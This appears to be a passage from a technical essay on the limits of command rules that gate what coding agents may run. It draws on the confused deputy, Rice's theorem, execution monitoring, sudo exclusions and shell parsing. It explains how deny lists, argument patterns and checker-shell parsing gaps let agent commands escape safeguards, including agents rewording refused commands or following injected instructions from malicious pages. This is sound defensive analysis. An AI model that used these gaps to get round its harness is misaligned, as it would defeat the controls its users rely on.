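A client program for a cloud service can run the same deletion command with credentials for a test account or a production account. The command often doesn't name the account, because the client reads the credentials from a file or an environment variable. Running it is harmless in the test account but may be disastrous in the production account.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an older and subtler version of this problem, from the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler was in a directory named SYSX. Tymshare's staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write files in that directory, so that it could record statistics there.

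The company's billing records were in the same directory, in the file (SYSX)BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had its license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Before the license, the operating system would have refused the same request because the user had no right to write to that file. The request became harmful without any change to the user's command or to the compiler's code for writing debugging output. Hardy says the error occurred when the staff added the license.

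He then considers whether the compiler could have prevented the loss by checking the file name. It couldn't reject every name in another directory, because users had good reasons to send output there. It couldn't reject every name in SYSX either, because some users might have legitimate access to files there. Rejecting only (SYSX)BILL would have protected one sensitive file and missed the rest, and someone would have had to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. People who write command rules face the same choice when they try to distinguish safe arguments from dangerous ones.

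According to Hardy, the underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources. It had the user's permissions for the user's output and its own license for the statistics, but it had no way to state which one it was using for a particular file, so it could use the wrong one. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Meanwhile, the rule for whether a program could open a file had grown to fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Each new permission created security problems in previously secure programs, and each new restriction broke working ones.

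Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a resource and grants access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would hold a separate capability for its statistics. Since the compiler would have no capability for the billing file and the user could not supply one, the attack would fail without any check on names. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different, and formally defined what it means for a program to be free of such attacks.

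Remote services often use the older design. In a post to a mailing list of the web standards body W3C, Alan Karp describes a service that checks who the user is, then uses its own credential to read and write the resources the user names. The service therefore needs access to anything a user might name. If a user names the service's billing records as the output location, the service overwrites them.

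An agent is in a similar position because it acts on its user's request but may also follow instructions found in a web page or a file. Its commands run with the user's credentials in either case. When the agent calls a remote tool, the service behind that tool may use a different credential. A rule that approves the wording of a call doesn't establish whose authority the call will use.

### Rice's theorem

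A harness could read the `Makefile` as well as the command, which would be enough for two short lines of instructions. But a `Makefile` can start any program, and there is a mathematical limit to what anyone can determine about arbitrary programs by examining them.

Rice (1953) proved the theorem in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. A set of whole numbers is recursively enumerable if some program can list its members, given unlimited time. Many different programs can list the same set. Each program is identified by a number, and the index set of a class A of such sets contains the numbers of all programs that list a set in A. An index set is recursive if an algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its number is in the index set. Sakharov states the theorem in the online encyclopedia MathWorld: if the index set of A is recursive, then A is empty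 or contains all recursively enumerable sets.

Rice's theorem applies to commands if we number every possible effect and treat each program as listing the numbers of its effects. Some programs delete the source directory and others don't, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether it does. The same holds for any other property that depends only on a program's effects, unless all programs have it or none do.

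The usual proof reduces the question to the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish. Suppose there were a perfect checker for scripts that delete the source directory. Take any program a and any input i, and write a script that does the following:

1. It simulates a running on i, as a pure calculation that touches no files.
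2. It deletes the source directory.

The script deletes the directory if and only if a finishes on i. The checker's verdict on the script would therefore settle whether a finishes, for any a and i, which Turing showed to be impossible. So the checker cannot exist. For a different property, replace the second step with any program that has it. (If a program that does nothing already has the property, the proof works with the opposite property instead.)

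Rice's paper also shows that an algorithm can eventually identify every program that lists a given number, by running all programs a few steps at a time and noting when the number appears. No algorithm can do the same for the programs that never list it. Someone can therefore confirm that a program is harmful by watching it cause harm, but no general method exists for certifying that programs are harmless.

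Rice's theorem rules out only a method that always answers and is always correct. Analysing commands in advance can still work, though people sometimes cite the theorem as proof that it is hopeless. Rice himself remarked that special methods will exist for particular functions, and a programmer can see at a glance what a two-line `Makefile` does. An analyser may also reject whatever it can't interpret. If it approves only scripts made up of operations known to be harmless, it never approves one that deletes the source directory, but it also blocks some harmless scripts, such as one with a delete instruction that never runs. Claude Code makes this trade-off when it asks the user about every command it cannot fully parse.

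The theorem also concerns unlimited time and all possible inputs. A harness that stops every command after ten minutes only has to determine what the command does in that time from the current state, which is easier. It can do this by running the command on a copy of the state.

A command rule that never reads the `Makefile` couldn't distinguish the two projects, even if the file were trivial to analyse. This limitation is more basic than the one Rice's theorem imposes.

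### What a monitor can enforce

A safeguard can also watch a program's steps as it runs and terminate it when it is about to violate a policy. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, called this approach execution monitoring and asked which policies it can enforce. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way.

Schneider represents a run as a sequence of steps, σ. For monitoring to work, a policy has to meet these conditions:

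- It judges each run on its own, by some test P(σ), without reference to other runs the program might have had.
- If a partial run τ fails the test, every continuation of τ fails too. Otherwise the monitor might stop a run that would have turned out to be acceptable.
- If a run fails, some finite beginning of it already fails, so there is a moment at which the monitor can act.

A policy that meets all these conditions is a safety property, meaning it requires that some specified bad thing never happens. Access control is one example, where the bad thing is an attempt at a forbidden operation. Basin et al. (2012) give another example, access rules that depend on the history of a run.

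A monitor can't enforce an information flow policy, because whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and the monitor sees only the run that actually takes place. It can enforce a stricter policy instead. Schneider's example forbids sending messages after reading a file, which takes a monitor with just two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". This policy will also stop many programs that would have sent something innocent. Whoever writes the policy must identify every way the program could send a message, and Schneider warns that some may be deeply buried.

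A monitor that works by stopping a program can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. For example, a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, but stopping the program cannot enforce it because time continues to pass. Similarly, once a command's request has reached a remote service, a monitor on the developer's machine cannot stop what the service does with it.

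*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) corrected problems in the earlier work and described more accurately what monitors can enforce. Other researchers showed that monitors that can suppress or insert actions, rather than only halt the program, can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. These findings don't change the comparison with command rules.

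In Schneider's terms, the start of the command is the first step of a run. A command rule checks that step, and its result applies to everything that could follow. The two runs of `make clean` begin identically, so a rule that rejects one rejects both. They differ only once one of them makes a request to the operating system to delete `src/`. A monitor that checks each request can let both commands start and stop the harmful one at that point.

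A monitor that stops a program halfway may leave the project in a worse state than before the command or after a complete run, because the effects of the earlier steps remain. Schneider also requires that the monitor see every relevant step, be protected from tampering by the program, and be able to stop the program. A harness that inspects command text meets none of these requirements once the command has started, because its inspection is already finished.

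Compilers and theorem provers are not execution monitors because they analyse all the runs a program might have, while a monitor cannot predict even the next step. In 2000, Schneider left open how much power a mechanism gains from information about all possible runs.

### Pinning scripts and versions

One reply to the argument is that a team could record a checksum, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, for the `Makefile` and every script it uses, and fix the versions of all packages. The harness would allow `make clean` only if the files still matched their checksums. Its decision would then depend on part of the state as well as the command's text, and the two projects would have different checksums.

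Pinning files works when they determine the command's effect, as they very nearly do in a release build that runs in a fresh container without network access. It works less well for a coding agent's ordinary tasks, because the agent changes the project and `npm test` then runs the changed code. If the team pins everything the tests load, each edit to those files invalidates the approval, but if it pins only the test script, the agent's new code runs unchecked.

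Other parts of the state are hard to pin at all. Wu and colleagues run a command once in a sandbox before deciding whether to allow it, but they acknowledge that a tool may behave differently later if its effects depend on time, randomness or its environment. Remote servers can also change between runs. Tymshare's compiler is the clearest example of why fingerprinting code is not enough, since its code would have had the same fingerprint before and after it received the license that made it dangerous.

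### Allowing only commands that do not vary

A stricter list could leave out `make` and `npm` and include only commands that have the same effects in every state. The closest existing example is Claude Code's read-only set, which users cannot extend.

The exceptions in Anthropic's documentation show how hard it is to fill such a list. Wildcards, hooks, search paths and network paths can each give a read-only command an effect beyond reading. Reading also has an effect, because the harness passes the output to the model. `cat notes.txt` discloses whatever the file contains at the time, which might be a shopping list or a password. The effects of these commands vary, but the variation is small and mostly harmless, which is a good reason to allow them.

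A list like this also excludes commands that coding agents need to do their work. An agent that can read files but not run tests cannot check whether its changes work.

A more ambitious version of the idea is to accept programs only in a form that can be checked. Schneider discusses proof-carrying code, in which the supplier attaches a mathematical proof that the program obeys a policy and the computer checks the proof before running the program. For some policies, a compiler can produce the proof automatically. This method is compatible with Rice's theorem because it rejects any program that arrives without a valid proof. Ordinary build scripts and test suites have no such proofs, so for now the method would reject nearly everything a coding agent tries to run.

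### Settling for a cautious rule

Although a text rule cannot be right in every state, it can err on the side of safety by blocking the command or asking for approval whenever a harmful state is possible. Schneider's analysis supports this logic, since forbidding more runs never causes a violation of a safety property. He also notes that, at the extreme, a policy that forbids every run is perfectly safe.

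How cautious a rule should be depends on how often the command is harmful and what each mistake costs. Suppose that a share p of the runs of some command would do damage, that the damage costs H, that a prompt costs B in time and attention, and that a person who sees the prompt refuses a harmful run with probability q. Asking is worth the trouble when

p × q × H > B

Suppose a prompt takes ten seconds and a harmful run wastes eight hours of work, or 28,800 seconds. If people always refused harmful runs, asking would save time when more than one run in 2,880 was harmful. Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command 13.6% of the time. At that rate, asking saves time only when more than one run in about 390 is harmful.

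People are probably much less likely to refuse a harmful command like `make clean`, because its text is the same whether it deletes compiled files or source code. A person who reads only the prompt has no reason to refuse. A rule that asks for approval therefore takes up the person's attention and prevents little harm unless they also look at the project. A deny rule prevents the harm, but it also stops the agent from using the command in the great majority of projects, where it is safe.

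Many developers will reasonably decide to allow `make clean`, because p is tiny in their own projects. But someone who can change a file in the repository can raise p to one there without changing the command. If a developer keeps the rule for a repository downloaded from a stranger, the estimate from their own projects no longer applies.

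## Why one effect can come from many commands

Different commands can have the same effect. A developer who wants to keep an agent from deleting files might write a deny rule for `rm`, the usual Unix command for this. The rule blocks `rm`, but almost any program can delete files through the operating system. Tools that clean or synchronise directories do so routinely, and a few lines of code in most programming languages can do it too.

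### What a complete deny list must cover

An operation here is a function o that takes each state s of the machine to a new state o(s). For example, deleting `notes.txt` takes a state that contains the file to an otherwise identical state without it. A command text t performs o in s if running t in s leaves the machine in o(s). To cover operations that only read, the state has to include the output that the harness returns to the model.

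A deny rule is a test on text, and a deny list blocks a command if at least one of its rules matches. Let B be the set of all texts the list blocks, and F(o, s) the set of all texts that perform o in state s. The list is complete for o only if, in every state s where the agent may work,

F(o, s) ⊆ B

Any command text in F(o, s) but outside B is a gap. F(o, s) is infinite, because adding a step that changes nothing to a command that performs o gives another such command. Listing exact texts therefore can't close every gap, so rule writers use patterns. `Bash(rm *)` covers infinitely many texts, but they all run `rm`. F(o, s) also grows whenever someone installs a new tool, and an agent that can write a file and run it can add its own programs.

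An allow list must likewise let through no text that performs o. Checking this means examining the commands on the list, whereas checking a deny list means examining every command that is not on it, including those for programs its author has never heard of.

Suppose 50 programs on a machine can perform some operation, and someone writing a deny list has a 90% chance of remembering each one, independently of the others. The chance that the list is complete is 0.9⁵⁰, or about one in 200. Even at 99% per program, it is only about 60%. Real omissions are not independent, since someone who doesn't know one obscure tool probably doesn't know the next, but a deny list is still harder to complete when there are more ways to perform the operation.

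### Permission rather than exclusion

Saltzer (1974) reached this conclusion in a paper on the lessons of building Multics, an early operating system that many users shared. The first of his five design principles for protection was to base it on permission rather than exclusion, so that nobody has access unless there is a reason to grant it.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) listed "fail-safe defaults", the rule that access should be based on permission rather than exclusion, as one of eight design principles. They credited it to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965. They argued that a mistake in a mechanism that grants explicit permission tends to block legitimate access, and the person refused soon complains. A mistake in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let something through, and nobody may notice, because people rarely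 attempt forbidden things in normal use. They also observed that the designers of any large system will have thought too little about some objects, so it is safer to deny access to them by default.

Two of their other remarks apply to command lists. Preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, which is hard to prove because the designer must show that they have anticipated every possible threat. They also expected users to make errors when translating their protection goals into "a radically different specification language". Someone who writes command rules must turn a goal such as keeping the customer database intact into patterns on text.

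Saltzer and Schroeder regarded their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and later writers have questioned the principle of fail-safe defaults. Massacci argues in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* that it may no longer be sufficient for connected cars and planes. Refusing a command can also do harm on an ordinary server. If an agent may stop a web service but not start it, the service can be left down. This is a reason to consider whole tasks when writing an allow list, but it does little to support deny lists, which have the same problem whenever they block one step of a sequence.

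### Enumerating badness

Thirty years after Saltzer and Schroeder recommended denying access by default, the firewall designer Marcus Ranum found the industry still doing the opposite. His *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005) ranks first "default permit", which lets everything run or pass unless a rule forbids it, and second "enumerating badness", the habit of listing every known bad thing.

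He thought blocking known threats had once been reasonable, when there were about 15 well-known ways to break into a network and an administrator could consider each one. By the time he wrote, an antivirus package recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while his own computer had about 30 legitimate programs. The bad list was about 2,500 times as long as the good one, and industry analysts he cited said it was growing by 200 to 700 items a month.

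Ranum described two occasions on which he identified what was normal and singled out everything else. In the first, a client wanted to divert known attacks on a bank's website, using a device in front of it that could redirect traffic by web address. Ranum persuaded the client to write a complete list of correctly formed addresses and divert everything else to a separate, locked-down server. In 1994 he had written software to alert administrators to unusual entries in a firewall's logs. The first version looked for known signs of trouble. The second discarded the entries he knew to be uninteresting and reported the rest, which included errors he would never have thought to look for.

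These are anecdotes from someone arguing for default-deny policies, and the evidence that the bank's list worked is his remark that the site had stood up well over time. When managers said they couldn't possibly list all their programs, he answered that they ought to know what their technology was doing. He conceded that a default-deny policy takes dedication and thought, and said this was why so few people had one.

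Dinis Cruz agreed with Ranum about default permit but raised a more useful objection. In *Hacking*, a post to a security mailing list, Cruz (2005) complained that most security decisions were still binary, such as a user's decision whether to let an application run with full privileges. A list of 30 approved programs can permit far more than 30 actions, because each program can do many things. Ranum's list of web addresses avoided this problem because each address led to one function that the bank had built.

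Software developers make the same mistake on a smaller scale when they filter a program's input. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws, has listed it since 2006 as *CWE-184*, which was called "Incomplete Blacklist" until 2020. The entry covers any protection that relies on an incomplete list of forbidden inputs. Recorded cases include a web-based mail product that blocked only some dangerous file types and a web application that filtered two kinds of address but missed a third. In a newer case, an AI agent platform's incomplete list allowed command injection, an attack in which input meant as data runs as part of a command.

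According to MITRE, developers often use lists of forbidden inputs as a quick fix instead of removing the cause of the flaw, and the lists tend to cover only the best-known bad inputs. They therefore look more effective in testing than they are, because they block the usual attacks but miss small variations. Part of the difficulty is that two programs can interpret the same characters differently. MITRE recommends using these lists only to detect suspicious activity and relying on lists of acceptable inputs for protection.

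Under that recommendation, deny lists are still useful for alerting an agent's owner, even when they don't block actions reliably. An agent that suddenly proposes a command on the list may have misunderstood its task or be following instructions from a malicious web page.

### Subtracting commands in sudo

The closest precedent for an agent's command rules is sudo, a Unix program that lets a user run commands as another user, usually root, the administrator account with full privileges. A file named sudoers lists which users may run which commands. An administrator can write `ALL` to allow every command and then exclude some with an exclamation mark, which creates a deny list and permits any command not on it.

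Administrators have long known that allowing every command except a few in sudo doesn't work. When an administrator asked about this on the project's mailing list, Bernier (2002) replied that such a grant is "exactly like giving root". A 2013 change to the manual, which CentOS keeps in its source archive, added a warning that this approach rarely works as intended, beside the description of the exclamation mark used to exclude commands. The June 2025 manual that Arch Linux distributes advises treating such restrictions as "advisory at best", because a user allowed to run everything else can run the forbidden program under another name or from inside a permitted one. ATO Pathways, a site that publishes rules for securing systems, has a rule that flags every exclusion in a sudoers file. It offers no automatic fix. Deleting the exclusions would not make the system safer, so the administrator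 has to decide again which commands people need.

Administrators can instead avoid permitting any program that can start others, but the manual calls this "often unworkable" because so many programs can do so. They can also control what a permitted program does once it starts. According to the project's own site (Sudo, 2021), version 1.9.8 introduced options that log the commands a permitted program starts, or check them against the rules and block those not allowed. The `noexec` setting stops a permitted program from starting any others.

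Sudo can intercept these commands by replacing the standard library functions that programs use to start other programs. This fails for programs that carry their own copies of those functions. On Linux, sudo can instead watch the system call that starts a program, which works for both kinds of program but interferes with debuggers. With either method, sudo checks a program just before it starts, so it checks commands launched by a text editor the same way as commands the user types.

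The remedy can have the same problem. The manual had an example that applied `noexec`, which stops a program from starting others, to a list of programs for viewing text. In *Question on noexec vs pagers & shell escapes*, Lucas (2013) noted that this list seemed to have the same weakness as a list of excluded commands. He asked whether the only safe course was to forbid every program from starting others and then exempt the few that need to, which is default deny applied to the programs a command can start.

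Sudo's interception also cannot stop a shell from reading or writing sensitive files itself, because no new program starts. According to the manual, a program running as root can do much damage on its own. For editing, sudo therefore provides `sudoedit`, which runs the user's editor with only the user's own permissions on a temporary copy of the protected file, then copies the result back. The editor can still start other programs, but they don't have root's authority, so the administrator doesn't need a list of the dangerous things an editor can do.

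### Restricted shells

Bash has long had a restricted mode that removes some of the shell's normal abilities. It prevents users from changing directory or altering `PATH`, and it disables several built-in commands.

According to the Bash manual, the shell's restricted mode is only one component of a useful restricted environment. The administrator should also set `PATH` so that the shell finds only a few verified commands, put the user in a directory they can't write to, and remove environment variables that change how commands behave. Scripts need separate attention because Bash lifts the restrictions in the shell it starts to run them.

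The shell's exclusions therefore depend on which programs are allowed and what those programs can do. GNU warns particularly about commands that let users start a shell. It also says that modern systems offer more secure ways to restrict programs, such as jails, zones and containers, which limit what a program can reach regardless of the commands it runs.

### Deny rules for agents

An agent's deny rules have the same structure as the subtractions in a sudoers file. Anthropic warns that a deny rule is not a security boundary, much as the sudo manual calls such subtractions "advisory at best". In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) define operations and deny rules much as above. They examined 1,709 real deny lists and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% left the operation they targeted partly open, mainly through less-known commands and commands with many purposes.

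Anthropic explains that when a command escapes a deny rule, the user's other rules and the permission mode determine what happens to it. The same deny list therefore supplements an allow list in Manual mode but is nearly the only barrier in `bypassPermissions` mode, where it amounts to Ranum's default permit.

Claude Code's matching leans towards caution. If a command begins by setting an environment variable, a deny rule still applies to the program that follows, whatever the variable, but an allow rule applies only if the variable is one of a few that Anthropic considers safe. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice that a mistake should result in permission being refused, but it doesn't help if a program is missing from the deny list.

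A deny rule for the whole `Bash` tool blocks every shell command, however it is worded. If a developer needs an agent to read and edit files but not run anything, that one rule is enough, as long as no other tool can run commands.

Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished security from what they called mistake prevention. Many computers of their day had features that could catch accidents but not stop a determined user, and they thought it would be wrong to claim that such features provided security. Deny rules for agents are also a form of mistake prevention. But Saltzer and Schroeder assumed that anyone who got past such a feature was probably doing so on purpose, whereas an agent can get past a rule without malice by rewording a refused command. A list that covers only the most common form of a command therefore protects less on the second attempt than on the first.

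### Permitted programs that run other programs

An allow list, the obvious choice after this history, also has a weakness. According to the sudo manual, once sudo starts a program, that program can do anything, including run other programs.

Let P be the set of programs on an allow list, and let S(P) be the set of programs that members of P can start. What the list really permits is

R(P) = P ∪ S(P) ∪ S(S(P)) ∪ …

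If an allowlist includes one program that can start any other, the agent can run everything installed on the machine, however short the list is. Adding a second such program, or removing one of two, barely changes what the agent can run.

Many programs that developers use daily are of this kind:

- Interpreters, such as Python, run whatever code someone gives them. They often don't need to start another program at all, because the code can delete a file or open a network connection itself. Even a perfect version of sudo's `noexec` would not contain them.
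- Build tools and test runners, like `make`, run whatever the project's files specify.
- Package managers download other people's code, and some run scripts from a package while installing it.
- Environment runners exist to start a given command in a particular setting, such as inside a container.
- Ordinary utilities may have an option that starts another program. The search tool `find` has one, and Git has an option that makes it run a program the user names.

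Permitting an interpreter gives the agent much of the user's authority. The interpreter can read the user's private files and use their saved credentials, even if the developer wanted it only to format some text.

Claude Code's rule matching deals with part of this problem. A rule that allows `find` with any arguments doesn't approve a search that also deletes files or runs commands, so in Manual mode the user still gets a prompt. The same applies to a group of programs whose purpose is to run another command in some special way. This protection doesn't cover environment runners. A rule that allows one with any arguments also allows every command the agent passes to it, so Anthropic advises writing a separate rule for each inner command, such as `Bash(devbox run npm test)`. Claude Code also warns at startup about an allow rule with a star before the subcommand, because the star would match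 options as well as the words the rule's author intended.

These measures are worth having, but each depends on a list of things to exclude. A rule that permits a program with any arguments is safe only if someone has listed the dangerous arguments, and a product that strips or blocks wrappers catches only the wrappers on its list. Broad allow rules therefore need deny lists, and those lists are incomplete because one effect can come from many commands.

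### Narrow rules and broad ones

A narrow allow rule leaves less to exclude. If a developer wants an agent to run a JavaScript project's tests without asking permission, several rules would allow it.

| Allow rule | What also runs without a prompt | What still causes a prompt |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| `Bash(npm test)` | Nothing else | Running one test file, or adding any option |
| `Bash(npm test *)` | The tests with any options | Other scripts in the project |
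| `Bash(npm run *)` together with the rule above | Every script the project defines | Installing or publishing packages |
| `Bash(npm *)` | Every npm command, including installing packages from the internet | Commands for other programs |
| `Bash` | Everything, except what deny and ask rules catch | Only what ask rules catch |

Each step down the table removes some interruptions. If an agent proposes 200 commands in an afternoon, the developer sees 20 prompts with a list that covers 90% of them and four with a broader list that covers 98%. The broader list is also quicker to write.

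The steps differ less in their possible effects than in their text. If the agent can edit the project's files without approval, even the rule in the first row lets it run its own code. A narrow rule limits what an agent will do by accident, because an agent that only means to run the tests will only run the tests. But the rule doesn't set a firm limit on what the agent could do.

A rule on arguments can permit a useful program only for certain targets, but Anthropic calls such patterns fragile. Its example is a rule meant to let a download tool reach only GitHub. The pattern fails to match if the same request lists its options in a different order, uses HTTPS, goes through a short link that redirects to GitHub, or takes the address from a variable. These misses only cause extra prompts in an allow rule, but the same pattern in a deny rule would let all of the variations through. For downloads,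 Anthropic suggests denying the general-purpose tools and permitting its own web-fetching tool for chosen sites, with a limit on the network itself where the restriction must hold.

Patterns on arguments can also match too much. In sudo, a wildcard matches spaces, so a rule meant to let operators read one family of log files also lets them read any other file they add after the log file's name in the same command. The manual suggests a stricter pattern for this case, and for anything complicated it recommends checking the arguments in a script instead of in sudo's rules. The star in Claude Code's Bash rules also matches spaces.

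When no rule covers a command, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle calls for refusing it, but a coding agent in Manual mode asks a person. Anthropic's testers refused so few prompts that asking about every unlisted command is closer to default permit than to default deny. A narrow list therefore brings more prompts without much more protection. Refusing every unlisted command would be true default deny. That suits an agent running unattended on a fixed job, where nobody is there to answer prompts, but it would halt an ordinary programming session as soon as the agent needed something unforeseen.

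The best way to shorten the list without permitting more actions is to allow scripts written for specific tasks. The sudo manual suggests putting the command for mounting CD-ROMs in a small script because users would find the exact command tedious to type. A team could likewise give its agent a script that restarts the test database and accepts no arguments, instead of permission to run the database client. Each entry on the list then corresponds to one task, as each address did on Ranum's banking site. The agent must not be able to change the script or anything it loads. A team can write scripts for the dozen tasks it repeats every day, but not for the commands an agent composes while looking for a bug.

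## Why the checker and the shell can read a command differently

A list of safe commands is useful only if the harness correctly identifies the commands in a line of text. A coding agent's harness usually parses the text to find them, then passes the original string to the shell, which parses it independently. If the two readings differ, the shell runs something other than what the harness approved. Web developers, database programmers and network engineers had the same problem long before coding agents existed. They first tried filtering text before it reached an interpreter, and most of those filters have since been replaced by other designs.

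### How a shell reads a line

This harmless command finds the words "to do" in a directory's text files and saves the matching lines:

`grep -n "to do" *.txt > found`

The Open Group (2024) publishes POSIX, the standard for how Unix shells should behave. Under that standard, a shell handles the line in roughly these steps:

1. It breaks the text into words and operators. This line has five words and one operator, `>`. The quotation marks keep `to do` together as a single word.
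2. It groups the words into commands. There is only one here.
3. It expands the words. If the directory contains `home.txt` and `work.txt`, those two names replace `*.txt`. At this point the shell also replaces variables with their values and nested commands with their output.
4. It removes the quotation marks.
5. It opens the file `found` for the output and drops `> found` from the command.
6. It starts `grep` with four arguments: `-n`, `to do`, `home.txt` and `work.txt`.

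`grep` receives only the list, not the original line, and applies its own conventions to it. It treats `-n` as an option that adds line numbers, `to do` as the text to find, and the rest as files.

A checker has to reproduce these steps to know what will run. If it only split the line at spaces, it would treat `"to` and `do"` as separate words. Current products have much better parsers than that, but the shell's language is unusually hard to parse outside the shell itself.

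### Why a separate parser can disagree

POSIX requires a shell to run each complete command before it splits the next one into words, so one command can change how the shell interprets the text that follows. In most programming languages, by contrast, a parser can analyse a whole program before any of it runs.

An alias is a short name that the shell replaces with other text. *Having Fun With 31.521 Shell Scripts* (Jeannerod, Régis-Gianas and Treinen, 2017) gives an example in which a script runs a program, then makes `x` an alias for `ls` if the program succeeds and for empty text if it fails. A later line begins with `x for i in a b`. If the program succeeded, the shell reads this as `ls for i in a b`, and `for` is a file name for `ls` to list. If it failed, the shell reads `for i in a b`, which starts a loop. Parsing the line correctly requires determining whether the program succeeds,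 and no method can do that for every program. Scripts avoid the problem if they define aliases only at the top level, outside `if` statements and loops.

The `eval` command joins its arguments into a string and runs the result, so the command that a checker needs to examine may not exist until the script runs.

Even without such features, a word's meaning depends on its position. `CC=gcc make` sets a variable and runs `make`, while `make CC=cc` runs `make` with an argument. The end of a line can mean four different things. *Morbig*, a paper by Régis-Gianas, Jeannerod and Treinen on a parser for the shell language, also reports that the grammar in the standard is ambiguous. The standard leaves some results unspecified, so two compliant shells can behave differently, and Bash uses its own grammar. A checker therefore has to match the shell that will run the command.

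These difficulties rarely matter in ordinary scripts. The parser that Jeannerod and colleagues wrote produced a syntax tree for 99.9% of 31,521 scripts that Debian, a version of Linux, uses to install and remove software. Producing a syntax tree doesn't guarantee that the parser reads a script as a particular shell would, but the figure does suggest that a careful parser can handle nearly everything people normally write. It is weaker evidence about text chosen to confuse a parser, which an agent's commands can contain if a malicious file or web page has influenced them.

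The harness applies its rules to the commands that the checker extracts from the text, which may differ from the commands that the shell runs. If the checker extracts a command that the shell doesn't run, the harness may prompt the user unnecessarily. If the checker misses a command that the shell does run, the harness may allow something its rules forbid.

Claude Code reduces the danger by asking the user about text it cannot fully parse. It treats a line that ends with an operator, such as `npm test &&`, as unparseable, so an allow rule for npm commands does not approve it. It also checks the file after a `>` against the user's rules for editing files, as though the agent had asked to write that file directly. These precautions help when the parser reports a problem, but a parser can also misread a command without reporting an error.

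*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) compared the approval checks of eight production coding agents with what Bash did when it ran the same text. It found that all eight approved some commands whose effects broke the policy in force.

### Command and argument injection

Command injection can happen when a program builds a shell command from its own text and someone else's data. MITRE's *CWE-78* gives the example of a website that looks up host names by running `nslookup` followed by whatever the visitor typed. If the visitor's text contains a character that separates commands, the shell runs `nslookup` and then runs the text after that character as another command.

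Removing dangerous characters works as a defence only if the programmer can list them all and no honest user needs them. MITRE gives the counterexample of a program that passes an email's subject to a mail program. People write semicolons and angle brackets in subject lines, so removing them changes the message.

MITRE recommends avoiding the shell where possible. Most languages have a function, such as C's `system()`, that passes a single string to a shell, and others, such as `execve()`, that take a program and a list of separate arguments. With a list, `nslookup` receives the visitor's text as one argument, and a semicolon in it has no special meaning. This protection fails if the program being run is itself a shell. In another of MITRE's examples, a Java function that normally starts a single program is used to start the Windows command interpreter, so all the special characters take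 effect again.

MITRE describes another form of the weakness, in which outside input selects the entire command. Programmers usually create it by accident because they didn't expect outsiders to reach that input. Coding agents with a shell tool have this weakness by design, since files and web pages that strangers wrote can influence the commands they propose.

Even when a command runs without a shell, the program still interprets its own arguments. In MITRE's *CWE-88*, which covers argument injection, a script runs `ls` on a file name that a user supplies. The script accepts only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens, so no character in the name is special to a shell. But if the name begins with a hyphen, `ls` treats it as an option and may list a whole directory tree instead of one file.

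A more serious case affected PHPMailer, a widely used library for sending email from websites. The library checked that a sender's address was well formed and then passed it to a mail program as part of an option. The rules for email addresses are loose enough that an address could correctly pass the check and still contain text that the mail program treated as extra options.

The remedies for argument injection depend on the program. Many programs treat everything after two hyphens, `--`, as names rather than options. The script could also require each name to start with a letter or digit. MITRE's general advice is to decode input fully before checking it, avoid decoding it again afterwards, and check data from several sources only after combining it. These steps bring the checked text closer to what the final program interprets.

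### SQL injection, magic quotes and prepared statements

Databases have their own interpreters, usually for the query language SQL. A program that pastes a visitor's text into a query has the same problem as one that pastes it into a shell command. *NT ODBC Remote Compromise*, an advisory by Astley and Rain Forest Puppy on a security mailing list, gave an early warning in May 1999. Microsoft's Jet database engine evaluated code inside text values, and that code could run Windows commands. Because Microsoft's web server queried the database with the system account's authority, a remote attacker could take control of the machine. The attacker's text passed through the query language and another programming language before it reached the command line.

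The problem also arises without an attacker. Suppose a company's website lets staff look up a colleague's telephone number. The program puts the surname they type between quotation marks:

`SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE name = 'Smith'`

If someone looks up O'Brien, the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name and reports an error when it reaches `Brien'`. This does no harm, but part of the surname has become part of the query. Someone could deliberately choose text whose leftover part is valid SQL and changes what the query does.

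| How the program handles O'Brien | What the database receives | Result |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Deletes apostrophes | `... WHERE name = 'OBrien'` | No match, because the directory has O'Brien |
| Adds a backslash | `... WHERE name = 'O\'Brien'` | The right number in some databases, an error in others |
| Doubles the apostrophe | `... WHERE name = 'O''Brien'` | The right number, if the program does this exactly once |
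| Uses a parameter | `... WHERE name = ?` and, separately, the value O'Brien | The right number |

PHP, a programming language for websites, once applied the backslash method automatically. According to the PHP Manual's *What are Magic Quotes*, a setting that was on by default added a backslash before each single quote, double quote, backslash and null character in incoming web request data. The setting was meant to help prevent SQL injection, and the manual acknowledges that it made some beginners' code safer without their noticing.

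Magic quotes escaped all incoming data as if it were going to a database that interpreted backslashes as PHP did. Much of the data went elsewhere, so people received emails with `\'` in them. Some databases follow the SQL standard, in which a backslash inside quotation marks is an ordinary character. Numbers in a query need no quotation marks, so escaping quotation marks does nothing to protect them. The article *Magic Quotes* concludes that the setting was not thorough enough to count as a safeguard for any purpose. The setting also made proper checks harder, because programs had to examine data that already contained added backslashes.

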